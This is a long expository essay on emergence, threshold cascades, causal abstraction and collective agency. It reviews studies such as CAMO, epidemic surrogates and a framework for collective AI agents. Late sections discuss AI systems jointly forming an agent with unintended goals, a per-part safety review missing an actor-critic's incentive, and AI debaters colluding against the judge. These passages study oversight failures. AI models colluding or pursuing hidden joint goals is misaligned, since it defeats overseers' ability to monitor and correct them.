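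Bedau argues that a glider gun in the Game of Life adds something to the explanation of its behaviour, even if the gun is nothing more than its cells, because any other gun of the same sort would have produced the same stream of gliders. He contrasts this with a messy configuration that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders without containing a gun, where the histories of the individual cells are the whole explanation. He also describes a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office is late. Each driver has their own reasons for being where they are, but once traffic passed a critical density, other cars would have blocked the road just as well. Bedau concludes that such patterns have a real autonomy, and not merely one that reflects what people find easy to calculate.

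The traffic jam is a better example than the gun. Bedau says that the gun's cells could have been different "as long as the result was a gun", but that condition is hard to meet in a game where changing one cell can change everything that follows. The jam, by contrast, survives almost any exchange of one car for another. List and Menzies similarly required that an effect survive changes in how its cause is realised.

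This robustness is separate from the need for simulation. In the ten-agent market, a line of arithmetic shows that five early sales lead to ten, so the sell-off isn't weakly emergent, yet it still happens when any seller is swapped for another. The six accidental gliders, by contrast, could be predicted only by simulation, and almost any change might have prevented them. So being hard to derive doesn't make a pattern a cause.

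We can test whether a pattern is robust by changing some of the parts and running the system again. This doesn't require settling the long-running dispute about Bedau's definition of weak emergence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what can't be derived concerns only our knowledge, and replies with a metaphysical reading. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* restates the idea as "explanatory incompressibility" and defends it against similar doubts.

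### One threshold in a hundred

A macro variable that looks like the obvious cause can also be nearly useless. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

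The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins because one person is rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins because two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the first person, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

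The average threshold barely changes. The third and fourth crowds below are additions to his example:

| Thresholds in the crowd | Average | Rioters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, …, 98, 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, …, 98, 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, …, 98, 98 | 49.50 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 1.00 | 0 |

The first and third crowds have the same average threshold but opposite outcomes. The fourth is far readier to riot than the others, yet nothing happens. Taking one point off one person's threshold lowers the second crowd's average from 49.51 to 49.50. If that person is the most reluctant, the change has no effect, but if it is either person with threshold 2, all 100 people riot. Setting the average is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like setting total cholesterol.

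Granovetter's equation shows which macro variable does the work. Let $r(t)$ be the share of the crowd rioting at step $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose threshold is at most $x$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)],$$

and the riot stops growing at the first point where $F(r) = r$. The function $F$ ignores who has which threshold, so it is a macro variable too, but it keeps the gap at 1 that the average hides. Granovetter also considers a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, his equation stops at about 4 rioters. If it is 13, practically all 100 join, although the average hasn't moved.

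Real crowds may be less sensitive to exact thresholds than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour more predictable. The second crowd in the table shows how this could happen. If any one bystander joins on a whim, there are two rioters, and the rest follow. If each of the 99 bystanders has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, the chance that at least one has joined is about 63% after one step and rises with each further step. Many language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so the exact gaps in their thresholds may matter less than they do in the model. Even so, you couldn't tell from the average threshold how easily a cascade starts.

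### Patterns that the agents can see

The number of people already rioting is a much better cause than the average threshold, because everyone in the square can see it. A false report of two rioters would start a full riot in the second crowd. The share of matching neighbours around the lake, by contrast, is only a statistic that the researcher computes. No household knows it, so a mistake in calculating it would not affect them.

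Suppose a local paper starts to print the share, and households want two neighbours of their own type, instead of one, once the printed figure is above 50%. When the share reaches 67%, the households form four blocks, and the eight at the ends of the blocks, who were content with one such neighbour, now want to move. If the paper misprinted the figure as 40%, they would stay. The share has become a published aggregate, like the posted price.

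The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte used the word "immergence" for this return journey, in which an effect that the agents produced together enters their minds and changes their beliefs or goals. Other modellers speak of second-order emergence when agents recognise a pattern in their own group and their response helps to maintain or change it. Epstein allows for such feedback as well, and gives the example of newborn agents whose behaviour depends on norms that earlier agents created. (Terms differ between authors. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, follow a classification in which "weak" emergence is the kind where collective rules influence individuals, which is not what Bedau means by it.)

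Feedback doesn't always require an agent to recognise anything. An agent that copies its neighbours and an agent that believes the group has a rule will both conform under ordinary conditions. If the neighbours suddenly stop, the copier stops too, while the believer may carry on or object. Agents that follow simple trading rules can only respond as the copier does. Language-model agents can also read a written description of what their group usually does and reason about it, so they may conform for either reason, and an experiment on conventions has to distinguish the two.

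### Looking for causes in a simulated delivery platform

When the agents are language models, the researcher no longer writes out the rule they follow. The rule is whatever the model does with its prompt, and nobody can read it as one can read the swap rule around the lake. Growing a pattern from such agents therefore leaves much of Epstein's question unanswered, because the researcher may not know which features of the agents produced it.

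Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to find these features automatically with CAMO, a group of five language-model agents that study a simulation from outside. Given a macro outcome $Y$, such as polarisation, the agents look for its causes in what individuals do and in the structures between individual and group, such as who meets whom.

1. One agent reads background literature and turns it into hypotheses about what might affect $Y$. A second merges them and defines each factor so that it can be computed from the simulation's records, for example as a ratio or a property of the network.
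2. A third agent adds a factor if it improves the prediction of $Y$, and drops any factor that the others make redundant. The aim is a Markov boundary, the smallest set of factors that leaves nothing else worth knowing for predicting $Y$.
3. Prediction often can't tell which of two linked factors affects the other. For the doubtful links, a fourth agent writes an intervention and a fifth runs it. Two copies of the simulation start from the same state, with the same random seeds for the environment and the scheduling, and differ only in the value at which they hold one factor: do(X = x) in one and do(X = x′) in the other. If the second factor changes as a result, the first affects it.
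4. CAMO then traces the surviving factors back to basic agent behaviours and settings. If the interventions contradict a hypothesis, it revises the hypothesis and goes round again.

The third step is what a simulation offers and a market doesn't. Nobody can rerun last Tuesday with one thing changed.

The main test was a simulated food-delivery platform with 12 merchants, 41 customers and 20 riders, which Yu and colleagues calibrated to aggregate statistics from the Chinese company Meituan. The outcome measures how disordered the delivery times have become. They built the platform around a known causal graph and hid it from CAMO, so they could count the mistakes. The table gives F1, a score that combines how many of the reported links were right with how many of the true links were found, and the number of wrong links of any kind:

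| Method | F1 | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard statistical method | 0.26 | 23 |
| LLM-KBCI, the best rival | 0.85 | 3 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| CAMO with GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 2 |
| CAMO with Gemma3-27B | 0.80 | 6 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 9 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, CAMO also found both factors in the true Markov boundary and proposed no irrelevant ones. The competing methods that used a language model also ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, so the fair comparison is between CAMO's 0.96 with that model and the 0.85 scored by one of those methods. With the two weakest models, CAMO did worse than that method.

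Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, this time with GPT-5 mini. Without the interventions, the number of wrong links rose from 5 to 10, but CAMO was just as good at finding the factors closest to the outcome. Without the first two agents, which supply the hypotheses, it found none of those factors and made 23 mistakes. The graph is scored differently in these runs than in the table, which is why the full system starts at 5. So most of the discovery came from ideas in the literature, and the interventions mainly removed false links. CAMO may therefore work less well for a pattern that nobody has written about.

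Three further tests had no known graph. One measured coordination between language-model characters in Smallville, a simulated town. The other two measured polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages in AgentSociety, a larger simulated society. For each outcome, the researchers ran 12 interventions, many of them deliberately weak or irrelevant, to see which had a significant effect. They then ranked the interventions using the graph each method had learned. On average, 60% of CAMO's top five interventions had a significant effect in each of the three tests, compared with 40%, 50% and 26% for the best rival in each.

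The scores for Smallville are what CAMO would get if only three of the 12 interventions worked and it ranked them second, third and fourth. Three out of five, or 60%, would then be the highest score any method could get, although CAMO's first suggestion would not have worked.

CAMO treats the macro outcome only as something to be explained. It reduces each run in the delivery test to a single row of data, and the graphs it learns have no loops. If polarisation halfway through a run changed what the agents did in the second half, the graph would not show this as an arrow from the outcome back to the agents. CAMO can therefore find what causes a pattern, but it cannot detect immergence, the pattern's effect on the agents.

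### What makes such a simulation believable

An intervention inside a simulator is good evidence about the simulator, but Yu and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer beyond it and that an unrecorded factor could still make CAMO's conclusions wrong. Xue and colleagues raise the same concern about agent-based models in general, which can show how a mechanism might produce an outcome but often lack evidence that the real mechanism is the same.

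A realistic-looking result is weak support for an explanation, as the fern example showed. The support is weaker still when the agents are language models, because their training text contains many accounts of segregation, riots and bank runs. The agents could recognise the situation and act out the familiar story, in which case the pattern would come from their shared training rather than their interaction. Disguising the scenario, or cutting the agents off from one another, would help show whether this has happened. Fluent explanations from the agents would not settle the question, because an agent can give a sensible reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

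Better evidence comes from comparing the simulation with the real system at the level of both individual agents and the group. The agents should make the same choices as the people or programs they represent when both face the same situation. The group should reproduce patterns that the modellers did not use to tune the simulation. Above all, the simulation should correctly predict the direction and rough size of the effect of changing the real system. The result should also hold when the modellers update the agents in a different order, reword the prompts or, if the agents represent people, use a different language model.

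The last condition doesn't apply if the target is a group of AI agents. A company that wants to know how its own 50 agents will behave can run the same models with the same prompts and tools, so it doesn't have to guess the rule they follow. It still has to simulate the customers, delays, prices and other companies' agents accurately, because each of these can alter what its agents see. Even a small difference can change the outcome. In Granovetter's square, a riot stopped because one person needed to see two rioters instead of one before joining.

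## When does a model of the whole predict what interventions on the agents will do?

A company that can simulate its 50 agents may still want a smaller model of them. Running every agent under every policy takes time, and a full record of what each one did doesn't show which features of the group matter. A model with a few macro variables would be quicker to use and easier to understand. But it could fit everything the group has done so far and still predict the wrong outcome when someone intervenes.

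Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. When it does, the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one.

### Two routes to one answer

The detailed model of the ten-agent market has 22 variables: ten for the first sales, ten for the responses, the posted fall and the total number of sales. Because all ten agents follow the same 2% rule, three variables can replace them. Let $N$ be the number of first sellers, $F$ the posted fall in percent and $T$ the total number of sales:

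$$F = 0.5N \qquad T = \begin{cases}10 & \text{if } F > 2\\ N & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

We need two maps to compare the models. The first, τ (tau), turns each microstate into a macrostate, here by counting the first sellers. The second, ω (omega), turns each intervention on the agents into an intervention on the macro variables. For example, ω turns "make agents 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 sell first and hold back the rest" into do(N = 5).

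There are now two ways to find out what this intervention does to the market as a whole:

1. Make those five agents sell in the detailed model, let the market run, and count the sales at the end.
2. Translate the intervention into do(N = 5) and read the result off the coarse model.

Both routes lead to a first fall of 2.5% and ten sales. Their results also match for the other 1,023 sets of first sellers, and when the display is faulty. For example, with one first seller and a display stuck at 2.5%, both models end with ten sales.

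Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this agreement into a definition. Let $M$ be the detailed model, $M'$ the coarse one, and $P_M^{\operatorname{do}(i)}$ the probabilities of the detailed outcomes under an intervention $i$. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

$$\tau\left(P_M^{\operatorname{do}(i)}\right) = P_{M'}^{\operatorname{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

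The left side is the result of intervening and then aggregating, and the right side is the result of aggregating first. If the agents act partly at random, both orders must give the same probabilities, not just the same average.

The definition puts two conditions on ω. First, every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the agents, which rules out coarse interventions that no one could carry out. Second, ω must preserve the order in which interventions build on one another. If someone makes five agents sell and also freezes the display at 1%, the coarse version of the combined intervention must add a frozen display to do(N = 5). Several interventions on the agents can share one coarse counterpart. For example, making any of the 252 possible sets of five agents sell corresponds to do(N = 5). If ω did not allow this, the coarse model could hardly be simpler than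 the model of the agents.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that exact transformations can be chained. If a model of the agents is an exact transformation of a model of their computer chips, and a market model is an exact transformation of the agent model, then the market model is also an exact transformation of the chip model. Causal abstraction avoids the problem Kim raised, that causes at each level might drain into the level below, because a model can be right about interventions at its own level whatever lies beneath it.

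The list of allowed interventions matters, however. Suppose someone forces agent 3 to sell and leaves the other nine to a random shock. The number of first sellers is still uncertain, so this intervention doesn't set $N$ to any value, and ω can't translate it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the same difficulty in an election. Its 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to two campaign advertisements in the same way. A coarse model that tracks only the groups' totals and the winner is exact if the only interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements, but it has no intervention that corresponds to changing one person's vote.

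### Five sellers, six outcomes

The three-variable model works because the agents are interchangeable. Suppose instead that agents 1 to 5 keep the 2% threshold, while agents 6 to 10 sell only after a fall of more than 6%. If agents 1 to 5 sell first, the price falls by 2.5%, which isn't enough to make the others sell, so the fall stops there. If agents 6 to 10 sell first, the same 2.5% fall makes agents 1 to 5 sell too, and the total fall reaches 5%.

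Mixed sets of first sellers give results in between:

| First sellers from agents 6 to 10 | Possible sets of five | Agents that sell in response | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5.0% |

"Make five agents sell first" is now an ambiguous intervention, with six possible results depending on which five sell first. The effect therefore lacks the insensitivity to realisation that List and Menzies looked for. No equation for $T$ in terms of $N$ and $F$ can be right for all 252 sets of five, so changing the equations can't fix the three-variable model.

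Total cholesterol fails in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues cite a medical consensus that raising low-density (LDL) cholesterol harms the heart and raising high-density (HDL) cholesterol protects it. If so, two diets could raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart.

Setting the number of first sellers is ambiguous only when the outcome depends on which agents sell. All 252 sets of five produce the same first fall of 2.5%, so "five sellers" is an unambiguous intervention if that fall is the only outcome of interest. Setting the number is also unambiguous with four or fewer first sellers, because no other agents respond.

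Keeping a little more detail removes it. Let $K$ be the number of first sellers among agents 1 to 5, and $L$ the number among agents 6 to 10. Then

$$F = 0.5(K+L) \qquad T = \begin{cases}5 + L & \text{if } F > 2\\ K + L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This model is exact again, and it has 36 starting macrostates instead of 1,024 sets of sellers. So the mixed market has macro variables that support reliable interventions, but the total number of sellers isn't one of them. Finding the right ones requires knowing that there are two kinds of agent, and this might not be clear from past records. If every shock so far had hit agents 6 to 10, five first sellers would always have led to a 5% fall, and the three-variable model would look exact until someone made agents 1 to 5 sell.

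The posted price doesn't have this problem, because there is only one way to make a display read 2.5%. If nobody has sold yet, a faulty reading of 2.5% makes exactly five agents sell. If some agents have already sold, the total also depends on who they were, but the instruction to make the display read 2.5% is still clear.

An average can also predict the effects of interventions when the agents differ. In a case from Rubenstein and colleagues that Beckers and Halpern restate, a group of variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ influences another group $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ through weighted sums. The average of the X's correctly predicts the average of the Y's if every X has the same total influence on the Y's, however it is divided among them. For example, one agent might raise a single listener's bid by 2 for each unit it adds to its own, while another raises two listeners' bids by 1 each. Raising either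 agent's bid by one unit adds 2 to the listeners' total, so it doesn't matter which agent's bid was raised, as it would if one agent had twice the influence of the other. The ten-agent market doesn't work this way, because a threshold makes the effect of one more sale depend on how many came before it.

### How a bad coarse model can pass the test

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too broad, partly because it compares probabilities, and well-chosen probabilities can hide a difference between the two models.

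For example, suppose a hidden fair coin decides each morning which group in the mixed market, agents 1 to 5 or agents 6 to 10, has the 2% threshold and which has the 6% one. Making either group sell first then leads to a final fall of 2.5% or 5%, with equal probability. A coarse model that predicts this for both interventions is exact, although on any given morning they have opposite results. If the coin were slightly biased, the two interventions would no longer have the same probabilities of each outcome. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a stricter relation, a uniform transformation, under which a lucky choice of probabilities can't hide such differences.

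They also object that the modeller can choose ω separately from τ. Suppose that, in the mixed market without the coin, nothing happens unless someone intervenes, and only two interventions are allowed. The modeller could have ω translate "make agents 1 to 5 sell first" as "set the number of first sellers to five", and "make agents 6 to 10 sell first" as "set the number of first sellers to five and the total sales to ten". A coarse model in which nobody ever reacts to the price would then pass the test, because the translation already includes the sell-off that the model was supposed to predict.

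Beckers and Halpern define an abstraction so that τ determines how interventions translate, which rules out this trick. Making agents 6 to 10 sell first fixes just the number of first sellers, so its only possible counterpart is do(N = 5). A strong abstraction also covers every possible intervention in the coarse model, not just those on an approved list. Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful version to be constructive abstraction, which sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters and computes each macro variable from one cluster. Counting the ten first sales in the original market is an example.

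### Measuring the error

Few coarse models of a real group will be exact, so it helps to know how far off they are. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, define the abstraction error as the average disagreement between the two routes:

$$d_{\tau,\omega}(M, M') = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim\eta}\left[d\left(\tau\left(P_M^{\operatorname{do}(i)}\right),\; P_{M'}^{\operatorname{do}(\omega(i))}\right)\right]$$

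Here $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and η (eta) sets how much weight each intervention gets. An error of zero means the coarse model is right about every intervention, except perhaps some with no weight.

For the mixed market, suppose a coarse model predicts a 3.75% fall whenever five agents sell first, which is the average final fall over the 252 possible sets of five. (Hoel's theory of causal emergence also averages over microstates.) If each set has equal weight, the model's average error is 0.36 percentage points. The error is largest, at 1.25 points, when all five agents are from the same half. An operator who controls only agents 6 to 10 can make only that set of five sell first, so the model's prediction will be off by 1.25 points every time.

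Earlier work by Beckers and others used the worst-case error instead of the average. Dyer and colleagues prefer the average because policymakers care about some interventions more than others and the average is easier to minimise. They acknowledge that a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a particular intervention.

### An epidemic with and without lockdowns

Dyer and colleagues use the abstraction error to train surrogates, which are cheap models that stand in for an expensive simulator. Their main test is an agent-based model of an epidemic. Each cell of a grid is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbours catches the disease at the next step with probability

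$$1-(1-\alpha)^k,$$

so with α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours the risk is 36%. Infected people recover with a fixed probability, and recovered people lose their immunity with another. A lockdown sets α to zero for about five steps.

The map τ records how many people are in each of the three states, but not where they are. Ten infected people packed into a block have fewer healthy neighbours than ten scattered ones, so the epidemic, like the ring of agents that watch their neighbours, depends on location as well as counts. A surrogate that tracks only the counts therefore can't be expected to match the epidemic exactly.

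The researchers tried three families of surrogate:

- **Equations only.** The standard differential equations for an epidemic, which treat the population as evenly mixed.
- **Network only.** A recurrent neural network, a type of program that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before.
- **Hybrid.** The same equations, with a recurrent network that corrects their output.

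In each case another neural network learned the part of ω that translates the simulator's three probabilities into three settings for the surrogate. The share of people infected at the start and the timing of any lockdown carried over unchanged.

Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate in two ways, each time on 1,000 simulator runs. In what they call "observational" training, the runs differed only in their starting conditions and in probabilities that stayed fixed throughout. In "interventional" training, the runs could also include lockdowns. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, admits that these names are misnomers. Both kinds of training set variables from outside, and they differ only in which interventions they include.

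The table gives the median squared error over five repeats on 1,000 new runs, where lower is better:

| Surrogate | Lockdowns in test, trained with them | Lockdowns in test, trained without | No lockdowns in test, trained with them | No lockdowns in test, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 0.815 | 2.239 | 1.842 | 0.436 |
| Network only | 0.348 | 4.944 | 0.413 | 0.295 |
| Hybrid | 0.335 | 1.847 | 0.359 | 0.252 |

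The hybrid trained without lockdowns was the best of the six models at predicting runs without lockdowns. When the test runs included lockdowns, its error was 5.5 times that of the hybrid trained with them. Someone who compared the models only on runs without lockdowns would have chosen the wrong one for deciding whether to impose a lockdown.

In one example, a lockdown began at step 7, and infections in the simulator dropped. The hybrid trained with lockdowns predicted this drop. The hybrid trained without them predicted that infections would rise briefly and then return to roughly the course they would have taken had there been no lockdown.

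A likely reason is that ordinary runs don't force the surrogate's first setting to represent infectiousness. The translating network can mix up the three settings as long as the rest of the surrogate compensates, and the mistake shows only when a lockdown sets one of them to zero. The size of the errors fits this explanation: training without lockdowns multiplied the error by 14 for the network alone, which can compensate the most, but by less than 3 for the equations, which can't compensate at all.

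On ordinary runs, the two surrogates with a recurrent network lost little accuracy, but the equations' error more than quadrupled, from 0.436 to 1.842. Dyer and colleagues describe the loss as minor, which doesn't fit the result for the equations. A model that rigid may be unable to fit both kinds of run with one translation.

Accuracy matters less to a policymaker than choosing the right policy. In the simulator, every lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown. Of the five network-only surrogates trained without lockdowns, one ranked "no lockdown" best and none ranked it worst. Among the surrogates trained with lockdowns, none ranked it best, but two of the five equation-only ones did not rank it worst. Dyer and colleagues suggest that future tests should check whether a surrogate ranks the options correctly.

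They also prove a limit on how often a surrogate can be badly wrong. The share of interventions with a disagreement of at least ε is no more than the average cross-entropy divided by ε, where cross-entropy measures how improbable the simulator's results are under the surrogate. The guarantee is weak in practice. Cross-entropy includes the simulator's own randomness, so it stays above zero even for a perfect surrogate. In the epidemic test it was about 1,990 for the best surrogate, so the bound does not rule out a disagreement of that size on every intervention. The measured errors are much better evidence that the method works.

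A second test used a simulator of grass, sheep and wolves, and the intervention was to reintroduce bears, which eat both animals. Including the bears in training halved the squared error of the network-only surrogate, from 330 to 165, and made it the most accurate surrogate this time. The hybrid's error fell only from 223 to 179. So adding textbook equations to a network doesn't always help, but training on the relevant intervention helped in every case.

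The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the epidemic simulator, but each one first needed 1,000 simulator runs and about 20 minutes of training. Even ignoring the training time, a surrogate would save time only after about 1,500 uses. The case for this method is stronger when the simulator is very slow, as it would be if every agent were a language model.

Dyer and colleagues choose τ in advance, arguing that policymakers usually know which totals they care about. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) instead uses interventions on a simulation to learn a simpler causal explanation of a chosen outcome. That could help when nobody knows which features of the group matter, as in the mixed market. Dyer and colleagues say, however, that the method assumes linear relationships and a single outcome at a fixed time, and becomes impractical for large simulators.

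### When can we treat a group as one agent?

People often describe groups as if they had goals, saying, for example, that a company wants a larger share of the market. This is also a coarse model, and if it works, it captures the group's behavior with very little detail. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to study when such a model works. They are concerned that several simple AI systems could together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually.

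An agent with a goal would have acted differently if a different action had served the goal better. To represent this, Jørgensen and colleagues use mechanised causal models, which have two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, such as an action or a reward. The upper layer contains each variable's mechanism, the rule that determines its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy. In the ten-agent market, making agent 3 sell once intervenes on the lower layer, and changing its threshold from 2% to 3% intervenes on the upper one.

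Mechanisms can depend on each other. A trader might lower its threshold if it learns that its rivals have lowered theirs, and they might do the same in return. The upper layer can therefore contain loops, and a solution is a set of mutually consistent policies. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) whatever the other mechanisms are. They mostly take a rational response to be a best response, a policy with the highest expected score given what everything else is doing. This definition alone is too broad, because even a thermostat stuck at one temperature counts as an agent if its utility function gives every outcome the same score. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if how it responds to its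 inputs changes when other mechanisms change.

A group counts as a collective agent if a coarse model that replaces the group with a single agent passes the two-route test. Here the interventions are on policies, payoffs and other mechanisms, and the coarse model must have the same equilibria as the detailed one.

Sharing a goal isn't always enough for agents to be modelled as one, because how they reason can also matter. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. The coarse model, which treats the pair as a single agent, is therefore wrong, since it has only one stable outcome and the detailed model has two. If each agent instead chose on the assumption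 that the other would adapt, both would pick 1, and the pair could be modelled as one agent.

### An actor and its critic

Conversely, a pair can pursue a goal that neither member has. Reinforcement learning trains programs by rewarding them, and one common design, the actor-critic system, pursues reward even though neither of its two parts aims at it. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction.

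In the simplest version there are two actions and two possible states of the world. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic predicts

$$q(a) = (1-s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1 .$$

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. If the chance of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, the critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice both times.

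Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities, and that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues suggested this model in 2023 but did not justify it. The single-agent model resolves a puzzle about incentives. A standard test for single agents, applied to the actor and the critic separately, finds that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. The pair does, because it gets the reward by influencing the state. A safety review that examined the two parts separately could miss that incentive.

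The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't predict what happens if somebody tampers with the critic's predictions. If the critic were made to overrate action 0, the actor would choose it, and the pair would stop maximising reward. An engineer who wants to change the pair's behaviour without changing the reward might well start with the critic, and would need the detailed model to do it.

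### Ruling a collective agent out

For safety, a proof that a group is *not* an agent could be more useful than a proof that it is. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first example, Proposition 16. Suppose the coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one. A coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The coarse description of its inputs loses no information, so that different detailed inputs always look different.
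- The mechanisms of the members that make it up are independent, meaning that they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some intervention on the detailed model. The members' rules are the same in both cases, so the members respond to any given input in the same way. Since the coarse inputs lose no information, the group also responds in the same way at the coarse level. The group is therefore not a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent must respond differently in at least some settings.

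The original ten traders meet the second condition. If the exchange made each sale lower the price by 1% instead of 0.5%, they would still sell after a fall of more than 2%. They might sell sooner or in greater numbers, but their policy would be the same.

The mixed market shows why the first condition is needed. Suppose a change elsewhere moves the shock from agents 1 to 5 onto agents 6 to 10. An observer who counts only first sellers sees five both times, but no further sales follow in the first case and five follow in the second. The group therefore seems to have changed its policy, although every agent has kept its rule.

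Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying results like this to AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides. Debate could fail to protect the judge if the debaters worked together towards some other goal, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would be valuable.

The condition of independent mechanisms will often be hard to check for language models. A deployed model with fixed weights always computes the same response from the same text, which suggests that its mechanism is fixed, but it may adopt a new strategy if its prompt explains that the rules have changed. The modeller's choice of variables determines whether that counts as a new policy or as the old policy with a new input. Anyone relying on the proposition would first need a careful model of what each debater can read.

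### Five countries and three voting rules

Between exact agents and non-agents there are matters of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much pollution to emit. Citizens gain from some pollution by their own country and lose from the world total. The coarse model replaces each country $c$ with a single agent, whose utility has the same form as a citizen's:

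$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

$q_c$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and the other letters are fixed weights. The interventions reduce individual citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate each set of 1,000 individual changes into changes in the five countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new examples.

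They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty the best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the citizens' votes. Under random dictator, one citizen chosen by lot decides. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur with no intervention:

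| Voting rule | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is mainly a check on the method. The citizens' utilities add up to a formula with exactly the same form as the country's, so each country is an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from imperfect learning. Median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed to fit.

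The failure under random dictator is harder to interpret. Once a citizen has been drawn, the country acts as a perfectly consistent agent with that citizen's goals, but the country's goals change with each draw. Much of the error must come from the draw, which no model could predict from the tax. The model might do better on a test that compared the probabilities of outcomes, as the definition of abstraction requires, than on one that compares single predictions.

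The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the intervention, so any model that learned that taxes reduce pollution would improve on it. A better comparison would be a neural network that predicts pollution directly from the taxes, without treating countries as agents. Without that comparison, the results support the claim that the agent model predicts well, but not that it does so because it treats countries as agents.

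### What a behavioural definition leaves out

Philosophers usually require more of a collective agent than predictable behaviour. Some require shared intentions, or members who understand one another as partners. Christian List and Philip Pettit require a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Jørgensen and colleagues set these requirements aside and ask only whether treating the group as a rational agent predicts what it does. This makes the question testable, but their test gives the same result for two groups that behave alike, even if the members of one agreed on a plan and the members of the other never exchanged a message.

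The framework also describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium, but not how they got there. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning agents can cycle through strategies in response to one another without ever settling. This is a serious gap for groups of AI agents that keep adapting to each other.

Agents that do not interact can also satisfy the definition. Ten traders in ten separate markets, each maximising its own profit, together maximise the sum of the ten profits. A single agent maximising that sum would do exactly the same, and would respond in the same way if someone changed the payoffs in any of the markets. The ten traders therefore qualify as a collective agent, even though Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the idea by contrasting an organised team with individuals who pursue independent courses of action. If the traders shared one market, where each sale lowered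 the price for the others, they would generally fail the test, because each would ignore the losses it caused the rest.

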